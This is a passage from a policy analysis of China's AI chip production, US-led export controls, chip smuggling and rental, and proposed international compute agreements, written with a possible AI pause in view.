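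### Why China makes few AI chips, and weak ones

An AI chip combines a processor, which does the arithmetic, with memory that feeds it data. China has trouble making both.

Factories print a processor's circuits onto silicon wafers with light, a step called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore uses older deep ultraviolet machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers. It exposes the same layer two, three or four times, a technique called multi-patterning, to draw finer lines than one exposure could.

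Multi-patterning works, but it is slow and expensive. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimate that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC. They also cite an estimate that SMIC's newest process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent. SMIC's circuits are also coarser. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects this twofold gap to last through 2030 because China probably won't have its own EUV machines before then.

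Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make up for low transistor density with larger processors, but larger processors are more likely to have manufacturing defects. If defects occur at random, with an average of *D* per square millimeter, the chance that a processor of area *A* has none is e^(−*DA*), so the share of working processors falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone processors work. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter AI processors would.

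Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimeters each. In the example, 18 percent of such pieces would work. The Ascend 950, its 2026 chip, uses two pieces of about 400 square millimeters, of which 35 percent would work. Huawei probably shrank the pieces so that more of them would work, but this made the chip weaker. It does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. On paper, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027.

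Memory currently limits China's production of AI chips more than processors do. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and the United States has barred them from selling it to China since December 2024.

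China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is trying to replace them. It has sent samples of a recent type of HBM to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's stacks work, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume.

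Huawei has also designed its own HBM, with data connections twice as dense as those in the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The design bonds whole wafers together, which requires very precise alignment. This could raise costs and reduce the number of working chips, according to the Russian article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). Huawei already sells AI chips with own-brand memory, but it does not disclose who makes the memory, so outsiders can't easily check how much exists.

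### Epoch AI's model of Huawei

Memory is the scarcest part, so Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The table gives Epoch's median estimates for 2026, and the last column converts them into H100-equivalents.

| Source of memory | Huawei chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, similar to that in phones | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
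| Foreign HBM stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, or about 880,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's count. Epoch expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth about 23 million H100-equivalents. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch's uncertainty range.

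Only 120,000 of Huawei's H100-equivalents come from chips with Chinese HBM, and that figure may be too high. Epoch assumes that CXMT will be using 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, and that a smaller company, XMC, will make a tenth as much. Tom's Hardware could not confirm that XMC had made any HBM.

Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026, and estimates what it could then make with Chinese HBM alone. The estimate uses forecasts that CXMT's wafer output will rise to 100,000 a month by the end of 2028, and allows for defects and a five-month lag between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. On these assumptions, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

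In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as China can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Nvidia can therefore produce almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei can with Chinese HBM. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in HBM shrinks to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it is still about 100 times ahead overall. More memory therefore helps China less and less unless Huawei's processors also improve.

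Epoch AI also tries an extreme case, in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would then rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch considers this implausible, since the memory alone would cost more than $40 billion.

H100-equivalents understate the value of Huawei's chips for some work. When Epoch measures output by how fast the chips can move data in and out of memory, Huawei's 2028 output from Chinese HBM is 3.2 percent of Nvidia's. But Huawei's software is less mature, so developers get less out of its chips.

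### Where the more optimistic forecasts differ

Forecasts that give China a larger chip industry mostly count processors. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) calculated that SMIC could print enough processors for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, or about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, four times Epoch's estimate for the year. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, expected Huawei to finish far fewer, because Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate that the immersion machines (the most precise deep ultraviolet type) that Chinese companies bought in 2024 could process several million wafers a year, far more than Huawei needs. These estimates are compatible with Epoch's, because the extra processors are useless without memory.

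The record of the SemiAnalysis forecast is a reason for caution about estimates based on HBM supply, though. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch now expects 1.5 million, mostly because Huawei accepted some loss of performance and put slower memory in half of them, an option that Patel and colleagues thought unsuitable for leading models.

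Assuming that Huawei makes more chips does little to change how it compares with Nvidia. The high case in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* has Huawei making 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Its output would still fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia would be selling more chips, and much faster ones. McGuire argues from this that American export controls are working and should stay in place.

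Huawei has since moved up the expected release of its next chip, the Ascend 960, from the last quarter of 2027 to the first. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, accounted for the faster schedule and still estimated that Huawei would make about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will have about 15 percent of the world's AI compute by 2031, measured by electricity use. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so China's share is smaller when measured in H100-equivalents. By the forecasters' figures, China has 11.5 percent by electricity use and around 5 percent in H100-equivalents. If that ratio held, its 2031 share would be 6 or 7 percent in H100-equivalents.

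Analysts disagree mainly about the 2030s. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese memory factories grow enough for Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Huawei also plans to stack processors vertically by then, which would let it pack in more transistors without finer circuits. The LessWrong post *serving llm on huawei cloudmatrix* argues that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, since American data centers will run short of electricity sooner. Progress on Chinese lithography machines has been slow. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that a Shanghai company announced a deep ultraviolet immersion tool in 2023 but has never put it into use. Work continues, however, as SMIC has been testing a tool designed for older chips to make advanced ones, according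 to Fedasiuk and Torres.

### What Horinger shows

The best evidence of what Huawei does with its chips comes from its Horinger campus. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus held 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 by August 2026, and would reach 104,000 by late December. Another building, now under construction, should bring the total to 141,000 in early 2028.

Huawei doesn't publish these numbers. Epoch measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much heat it could remove, and from that how much electricity the chips could use. Epoch then inferred the mix of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch compared its figure of 286 megawatts for the four buildings cooled for AI with the capacity of the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts).

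Cottier and Bye expect Huawei's Horinger data center to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028 (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). They attribute the gap to American export controls, since China has plenty of electricity.

Horinger is weaker evidence about what China can make by itself. Epoch thinks the campus contains about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of an older model. Engineers who took apart a 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so the campus may have been built largely from foreign parts that Huawei can no longer buy. The building due in 2028 will be a better test because its Ascend 950s will depend far more on SMIC.

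The satellite images also suggest that a coalition without China could follow the construction of large Chinese data centers without sending inspectors. But Huawei announced this data center publicly, so the images are weak evidence of whether outsiders could find a site that the Chinese government wanted to hide. They also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

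### A small share can still train a large model

Epoch and McGuire compare China with Nvidia because they want to know who will win a commercial and strategic race. For a pause, China's share of compute matters less than whether it has enough to train a dangerous system.

The largest training run with a public estimate by September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. If each H100-equivalent reaches 40 percent of its on-paper 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 of them would perform 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

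The next table applies the same calculation to Chinese compute. The last column assumes that the chips reach only 20 percent of their speed.

| Compute devoted to the run | H100-equivalents | Days at 40 percent | Days at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 179 | 357 |
| Horinger, late December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 | 139 | 278 |
| Huawei's 2026 chips with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 121 | 241 |
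| All of Huawei's 2026 chips except those with slower memory | 500,000 | 29 | 58 |

A single Chinese campus could therefore match the largest known run of 2025 in about six months at the higher speed or a year at the lower one. The chips that Huawei made in 2026 with Chinese HBM could do the same, if Epoch's estimate of them is right. Huawei's annual output would have to fall to a small fraction of its present level to be too low for such a run, and even then the chips already in China would be more than enough.

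The 20 percent column may be closer to what Chinese developers could achieve on Huawei's chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes Huawei's software as prone to bugs and crashes, and notes that the largest training runs Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed and went back to Nvidia's.

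There are signs that this obstacle is shrinking. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as unverified. Huawei is assembling a cluster of 256,000 chips, according to the Russian article *Huawei замахнулась на ИИ-кластеры в пять раз крупнее Colossus Илона Маска*. If they are Ascend 950s, the cluster would be equivalent to about 130,000 H100s. Even if poor software doubled the length of a training run, it would add only months, and a government that expected its competitors to be idle for two years could wait that long.

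A better objection is that the 2025 run is already out of date. McGuire reports that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. On that trend, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would take about 3 × 10^27 operations. That would occupy 100,000 H100-equivalents for more than two years, or 880,000 for about 100 days. To finish that quickly, China would have to commit the equivalent of Huawei's whole output for the year to a single project. Developers also need a great deal of compute for experiments before they start a large run.

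Better algorithms would shorten the time China needs to catch up. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer at the end of 2026 could match the 2025 model with about a quarter of the operations. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, this would take little more than a month. China's small share of the world's compute would therefore slow its progress past the frontier much more than its progress to the level of the previous year's models. How long it would need to get from that level to the frontier also depends on what it can learn from the leaders.

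### If the members stop and China keeps building

The percentages above assume that Nvidia keeps growing. If the pause also stopped members from making AI chips, China's share would rise every year, however slowly its factories expanded.

China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. By a rough calculation, Huawei's 2026 output and a smaller amount from other Chinese designers would bring this to about 3 million by the end of that year, excluding 2026 imports. The rest of the world would then have around 47 million. If Huawei makes 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with about two-thirds of China's HBM, all Chinese designers together might make 1.5 million.

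If the members stopped at the end of 2026 and China added 1.5 million in each of the next two years, which is generous for 2027, China would have 6 million at the end of 2028. That is twice what it started with, but less than the roughly 7 million that Epoch expected OpenAI alone to have by the end of 2026. At the same rate, China would need about 30 years to match what the members had when they stopped.

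The result is very different if China's factories grow as they do in Epoch's optimistic case. Epoch points out that even if Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level, it would be about seven times Huawei's in 2030, but a pause on chip production would reduce Nvidia's output to zero. At 15 million H100-equivalents a year, the middle of Epoch's range for 2030, Huawei would need about three years to make as many as the members had at the start. So for a pause of one or two years, the main problem is the compute China already has, but over the decades the MIRI draft allows for, its factories matter more.

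A halt to chip production would also make Epoch's extreme smuggling case more plausible. The amount in that case, ten times Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM in 2028, would be about nine-tenths of what Nvidia uses, or roughly 40 percent of the world's output, by Epoch's figures. No smuggler could divert that much while Nvidia was competing for every stack. If the members stopped making AI chips, the memory makers would suddenly lose their best customers and have idle factories. Their governments would have to close those factories, convert them to ordinary memory, or guard what they produced, because China would be the obvious buyer. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators have already asked the United States in trade talks to loosen its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

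China might also change how it uses its own factories. CXMT devotes only about a tenth of its memory wafers to HBM, and it has little commercial reason to raise that share quickly, because ordinary memory is earning it record profits. Epoch expects the share to reach 20 percent in 2028. If the Chinese government ordered CXMT to raise the share to half, Huawei could make about 2.5 million H100-equivalents that year instead of 1 million, provided that SMIC made enough processors and CXMT could get the equipment for stacking. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make millions more AI processors by shifting a small part of its capacity away from phone processors.

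The main limit would probably be chip production rather than money. McGuire notes that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as Chinese ones in late 2025, and that the Chinese companies held back mainly because they couldn't get chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can make. Cutting off Nvidia's chips and foreign data centers would bring Huawei more customers, but it could not serve them until more factories opened. CXMT's next large plant, in Shanghai, is due to produce in volume in 2027, and the buildings at Horinger have taken about two years each.

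The Chinese government might see a pause elsewhere as a chance to take the lead and treat AI chips as an emergency project, or it might relax, since its companies would no longer be losing ground to American ones. Foreign suppliers could also slow China's chip production by refusing to maintain the lithography machines that SMIC already owns. Fedasiuk and Torres say these machines need specialized servicing about every six months, often from ASML's own staff.

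## Export controls since 2022 as a test of a chip coalition without China

Since October 2022 the United States and several allies have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. These export controls are the closest thing yet to a compute coalition without China. The controls are less demanding for members than a pause would be, since members lose sales to one country but keep building AI themselves. If members have struggled to maintain the controls, they would probably struggle more to maintain a pause.

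### How the United States built the coalition

| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States bans sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Tighter |
| July and September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands, start requiring licenses for more types of chipmaking machine | Tighter |
| October 2023 | The United States tightens and widens its chip rules | Tighter |
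| December 2024 | The United States bans sales of high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The United States requires licenses for the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The United States drops a planned system of limits on chip exports to most countries | Looser |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction | Looser |
| January 2026 | The United States starts approving sales of the stronger H200 case by case | Looser |
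| November 2026 | The United States restricts the renting of AI chips abroad to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The United States could restrict chip exports alone, because Nvidia and AMD are American. It needed allies to restrict chipmaking machines, because ASML is Dutch and several other important toolmakers are Japanese. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed in early 2023, but their rules took effect nine to eleven months after the American ones, and Chinese factories used the time to stock up. Even so, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT 2026) attributes the scarcity of compute in China partly to the American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

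The memory ban did not depend on allied consent. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, but the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, and companies that defy it risk losing access to that technology. The coalition therefore relies partly on agreement between governments and partly on American threats to companies. The threats still work. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the November 2026 rule, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

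Companies kept selling China what the rules allowed. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within the American limits, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth before the April 2025 restriction, equal in processing power to about 220,000 H100s. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, the same money would have bought about 580,000 H100s. The rules therefore made compute about 2.6 times as expensive for Chinese buyers of H20s, although the chip's fast memory made it better at running models than its processing power suggests. Companies in allied countries also did business with Chinese firms. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller writes that Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data center in Japan.

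### How Washington loosened its own rules

In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. The formal rule followed in January, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. Each chip also had to pass independent tests in the United States, where it was subject to a 25 percent tariff on its way to China.

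Officials do not seem to have checked buyers very strictly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A New York Times investigation, summarized in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, found that one approved buyer's address was an empty building and that the buyer's owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions.

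Few of the chips reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government kept them out. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under Chinese import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

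Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. That is half as much compute as all Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending in October, enough for about 77,000 chips at $31,000 each. Nvidia may not have counted the rest as sold, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

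Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why. It had also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The United States had therefore relaxed its own rules within four years, and China did more than the United States to limit the damage.

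The commercial motive was strong. If the 25 percent tariff applied to all of Nvidia's licensed sales in that quarter, the US government earned about $600 million. Miller points out that Nvidia would have little bargaining power in a market dominated by a few American developers, so it has an interest in keeping Chinese AI companies in business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls were giving the Chinese market to Huawei. Trump accepted this argument despite opposition in Congress and his own administration, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. A pause would end Nvidia's sales everywhere, so the company would have much more reason to lobby against it.

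In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group analysis of US policy, Goujon and Reynolds see Washington choosing between trading its export controls for concessions from China and enforcing them firmly, and they expect something in between. That may be enough to keep a commercial lead, but members of a pause would have to trust the US government not to trade the limits away at the next summit.

### Smuggled chips

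Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end most of China's compute would be smuggled.

Epoch combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. For the first, it counted the chips that indictments and journalists described as diverted on their way to legitimate buyers, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to allow for false reports and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles and added an allowance for buyers who bypass them, which gave 700,000.

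The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's middle guess is that authorities and journalists find a quarter of it, so it multiplies the known cases by four. At a detection rate of 10 percent, the multiplier would be ten. Epoch based the 25 percent partly on research on tax evasion, which may not apply well to chip smuggling. Nine-tenths of the known H100-equivalents come from two cases, an American prosecution over servers made by Supermicro and the reports about Megaspeed. The prosecution is still under way, and US authorities are investigating Megaspeed.

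Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their method to 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents over both years. Epoch's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were recent models. The overlap provides only limited confirmation, since ChinaTalk started from the think tank's estimate and Epoch used parts of it.

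Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though these may include chips from the known cases.

Enforcement has been thin. The United States had only eight export-control officers at its embassies in 2025, and one covered all of Southeast Asia, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The government plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later. According to an indictment, an officer who went to check one company's servers in December 2025 inspected dummies. Inspectors in a pause would face the same trick, so they would need chips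 that can prove their identity cryptographically.

Smugglers moved only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, but a pause would leave far more chips to guard. If 3 percent of the roughly 47 million H100-equivalents outside China leaked, China would gain 1.4 million, nearly half as many as it already has. Owners of idle chips would also have a stronger motive to sell, although guards could watch sealed data centers more easily than shipments in transit.

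### Rented chips

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips rented in foreign data centers provided 24 percent of China's compute that year and smuggled chips 22 percent, Mint reports. The institute put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to a summary on the Russian site ServerNews, so rented chips would account for about 1.1 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts rented chips, estimates that China has access to an eighth of the world's compute.

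Such estimates change quickly. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of China's compute was rented. By November, it had lowered this estimate to a fifth in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. But it also calculated that rented clusters make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, because they are larger than clusters built from Chinese chips.

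The November 2026 rule is an attempt to stop this. Suppliers now need an American license to provide advanced chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites about 750 H100s as the equivalent. Data centers that already rent out more than that have 90 days to get a license. Under the rule, the Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

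A day after the rule took effect, a Dubai company abandoned a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. Other operators had already written contracts that let them drop Chinese customers if American rules changed. Mint quotes industry officials who expect some small firms to turn to smuggling instead.

The rule may not last, though. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The firm adds that the department had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its authority, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. Congress has not passed one. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule, because Trump pressed Nvidia's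 board a week later to reinstate Huang, who had resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

Renting is much less dangerous to a pause than smuggling, because rented chips would stop along with the members' other machines, while smuggled chips are already in China, beyond the members' reach.

### Whether the controls have worked

Gray-market prices are good evidence that the controls restrict China's access to chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that if they could get enough chips legally or from Huawei. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute, according to *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a transcript from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

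The effect on the quality of Chinese models is much smaller. By the same account, they trail the best American models by about six and a half months. This is partly because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, so they need less compute to reach the same level. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to nine months as American companies crack down on distillation and the controls tighten. ChinaTalk estimates that the November rule would add about six months to the American lead if the United States enforces it.

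These delays are short compared with Buterin's one to two years, but compute would matter more in a pause because Chinese developers would have no new American models to distill.

Critics say the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes this argument for commercial reasons, but there is also evidence from outside Nvidia. Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that China was campaigning aggressively to localize nearly every part of the chip supply chain. The controls also gave Huawei a guaranteed market among customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Once Huawei can supply those customers, the coalition will have no leverage from denying them Nvidia chips.

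The main dispute is over how much the controls caused China's shift to domestic chips. China had large programs to replace foreign chips years before 2022. When the United States offered H20s and H200s again, the Chinese government blocked or rationed them to protect domestic chipmakers. Either the controls had convinced it that American supply was unreliable, in which case selling again came too late, or it would have protected its own industry anyway. Neither explanation suggests that more sales would now slow Huawei down.

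The critics' point is serious for a pause lasting decades, as the MIRI draft envisages, but much less so for one lasting a year or two. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, raises a different objection, that limits on training compute may not stop China from gaining an advantage in industrial AI, because freely available models need less hardware and Chinese factories generate their own data. This matters for trade competition but little for a regime that aims to stop superintelligence.

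### China's countermeasures

China can also withhold materials that coalition members need. It produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Gallium, germanium and antimony go into semiconductors, satellites and weapons.

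In December 2024 China banned exports of those three minerals to the United States, in retaliation for the memory ban and other new chip curbs. It put controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, and extended them in October. These controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war, according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi agreed a truce that month, and China suspended the mineral ban and the October controls for a year. It has since extended the suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January 2027 and of the October controls to 10 January 2027.

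Under the suspension, exporters still need licenses and sales to the US military remain illegal, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Because the extensions are so short, China can threaten every few months to restore the ban. It can also treat coalition members differently. BOL News reports that it is unclear whether Japan will get similar relief from China's rare earth restrictions.

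China has threatened to retaliate against the rule on rented chips but has not yet done so. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, thinks Xi would rather use his relationship with Trump to stop further controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If China can influence the coalition's leader directly, it has less need to punish the coalition's members.

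### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has proposed turning the controls into a permanent regime with obligations for its members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models the regime on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would certify that a country properly regulates its most advanced AI developers, and only certified countries could import state-of-the-art chips.

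The Secure Chips Agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity in a registry.
2. Members record each change of owner, and auditors check chips at random.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips themselves.
4. The agreement supports the agency's own safeguards and monitoring.

Belfield considers chips easier to control than nuclear materials. Each type of equipment that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He admits that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made large clusters less important.

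Today the United States restricts Chinese companies because of where they have their headquarters, regardless of their safety practices. Under Belfield's plan, China could qualify for chips by regulating its developers and accepting monitoring. Its government might still decline, given how few H200s it has let in.

Belfield did not design the agreement for a pause, and it would suit one poorly. The main incentive it offers for joining is access to new chips. If a pause halted chip production, there would be no new chips to withhold, and a country that stayed out would lose only its place in the queue afterward. The threat would be stronger before a pause, because after two years without new chips a country would have only 16 percent of the compute it expected from growth at the recent rate.

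The agreement might restrain the United States more than its own export controls do. To allow sales to an uncertified buyer, an American president would have to break a treaty or persuade the agency to reverse its decision. Trump needed only his own Commerce Department to approve sales of the H200 to China.

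## A regime without the United States: what the chip-making countries could withhold

If the United States refused to join a pause, the members could not switch off American AI chips, but they could stop supplying new ones. Nearly all advanced AI processors come from Taiwan, most of their high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea, and the machines that print the processors come from the Netherlands. In November 2025 a group of researchers proposed that smaller countries use their economic power to stop both superpowers from building superintelligence. But the supplier countries they would need depend on the United States for parts, software and military protection.

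### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, argues that middle powers (states other than the United States and China with real economic or technological weight) have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and can do little on their own to stop one. A middle power could ally itself with a superpower and hope the superpower wins, a strategy the researchers call "Vassal's Wager". For this to succeed, the superpower would have to win, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war, and even then the ally would have no recourse if the superpower ignored its sovereignty.

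One proposed alternative is for middle powers to form a coalition that deters everyone, including its own members, from building superintelligence. Members would accept inspections and limits, such as those in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, and then press other countries to accept them too. They would impose comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members.

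Penalties would grow as an outsider's research became more dangerous, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all members would act together so that no single country faced all the retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

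The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The researchers think a coalition this size could put real pressure on a superpower, and could form without including one. As the coalition grew, staying outside would do a country more harm. Eventually one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would be isolated.

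These thresholds do not depend on who makes the chips. On rough 2025 figures, the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together have about 11 percent of the world's GDP and 4 percent of its people, so they could not start the agreement alone. Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Britain, Canada, Brazil and India could, but that coalition would not include ASML, TSMC or any major maker of high-bandwidth memory. Its main way to restrict the chip supply would be to withhold the German parts in ASML's machines.

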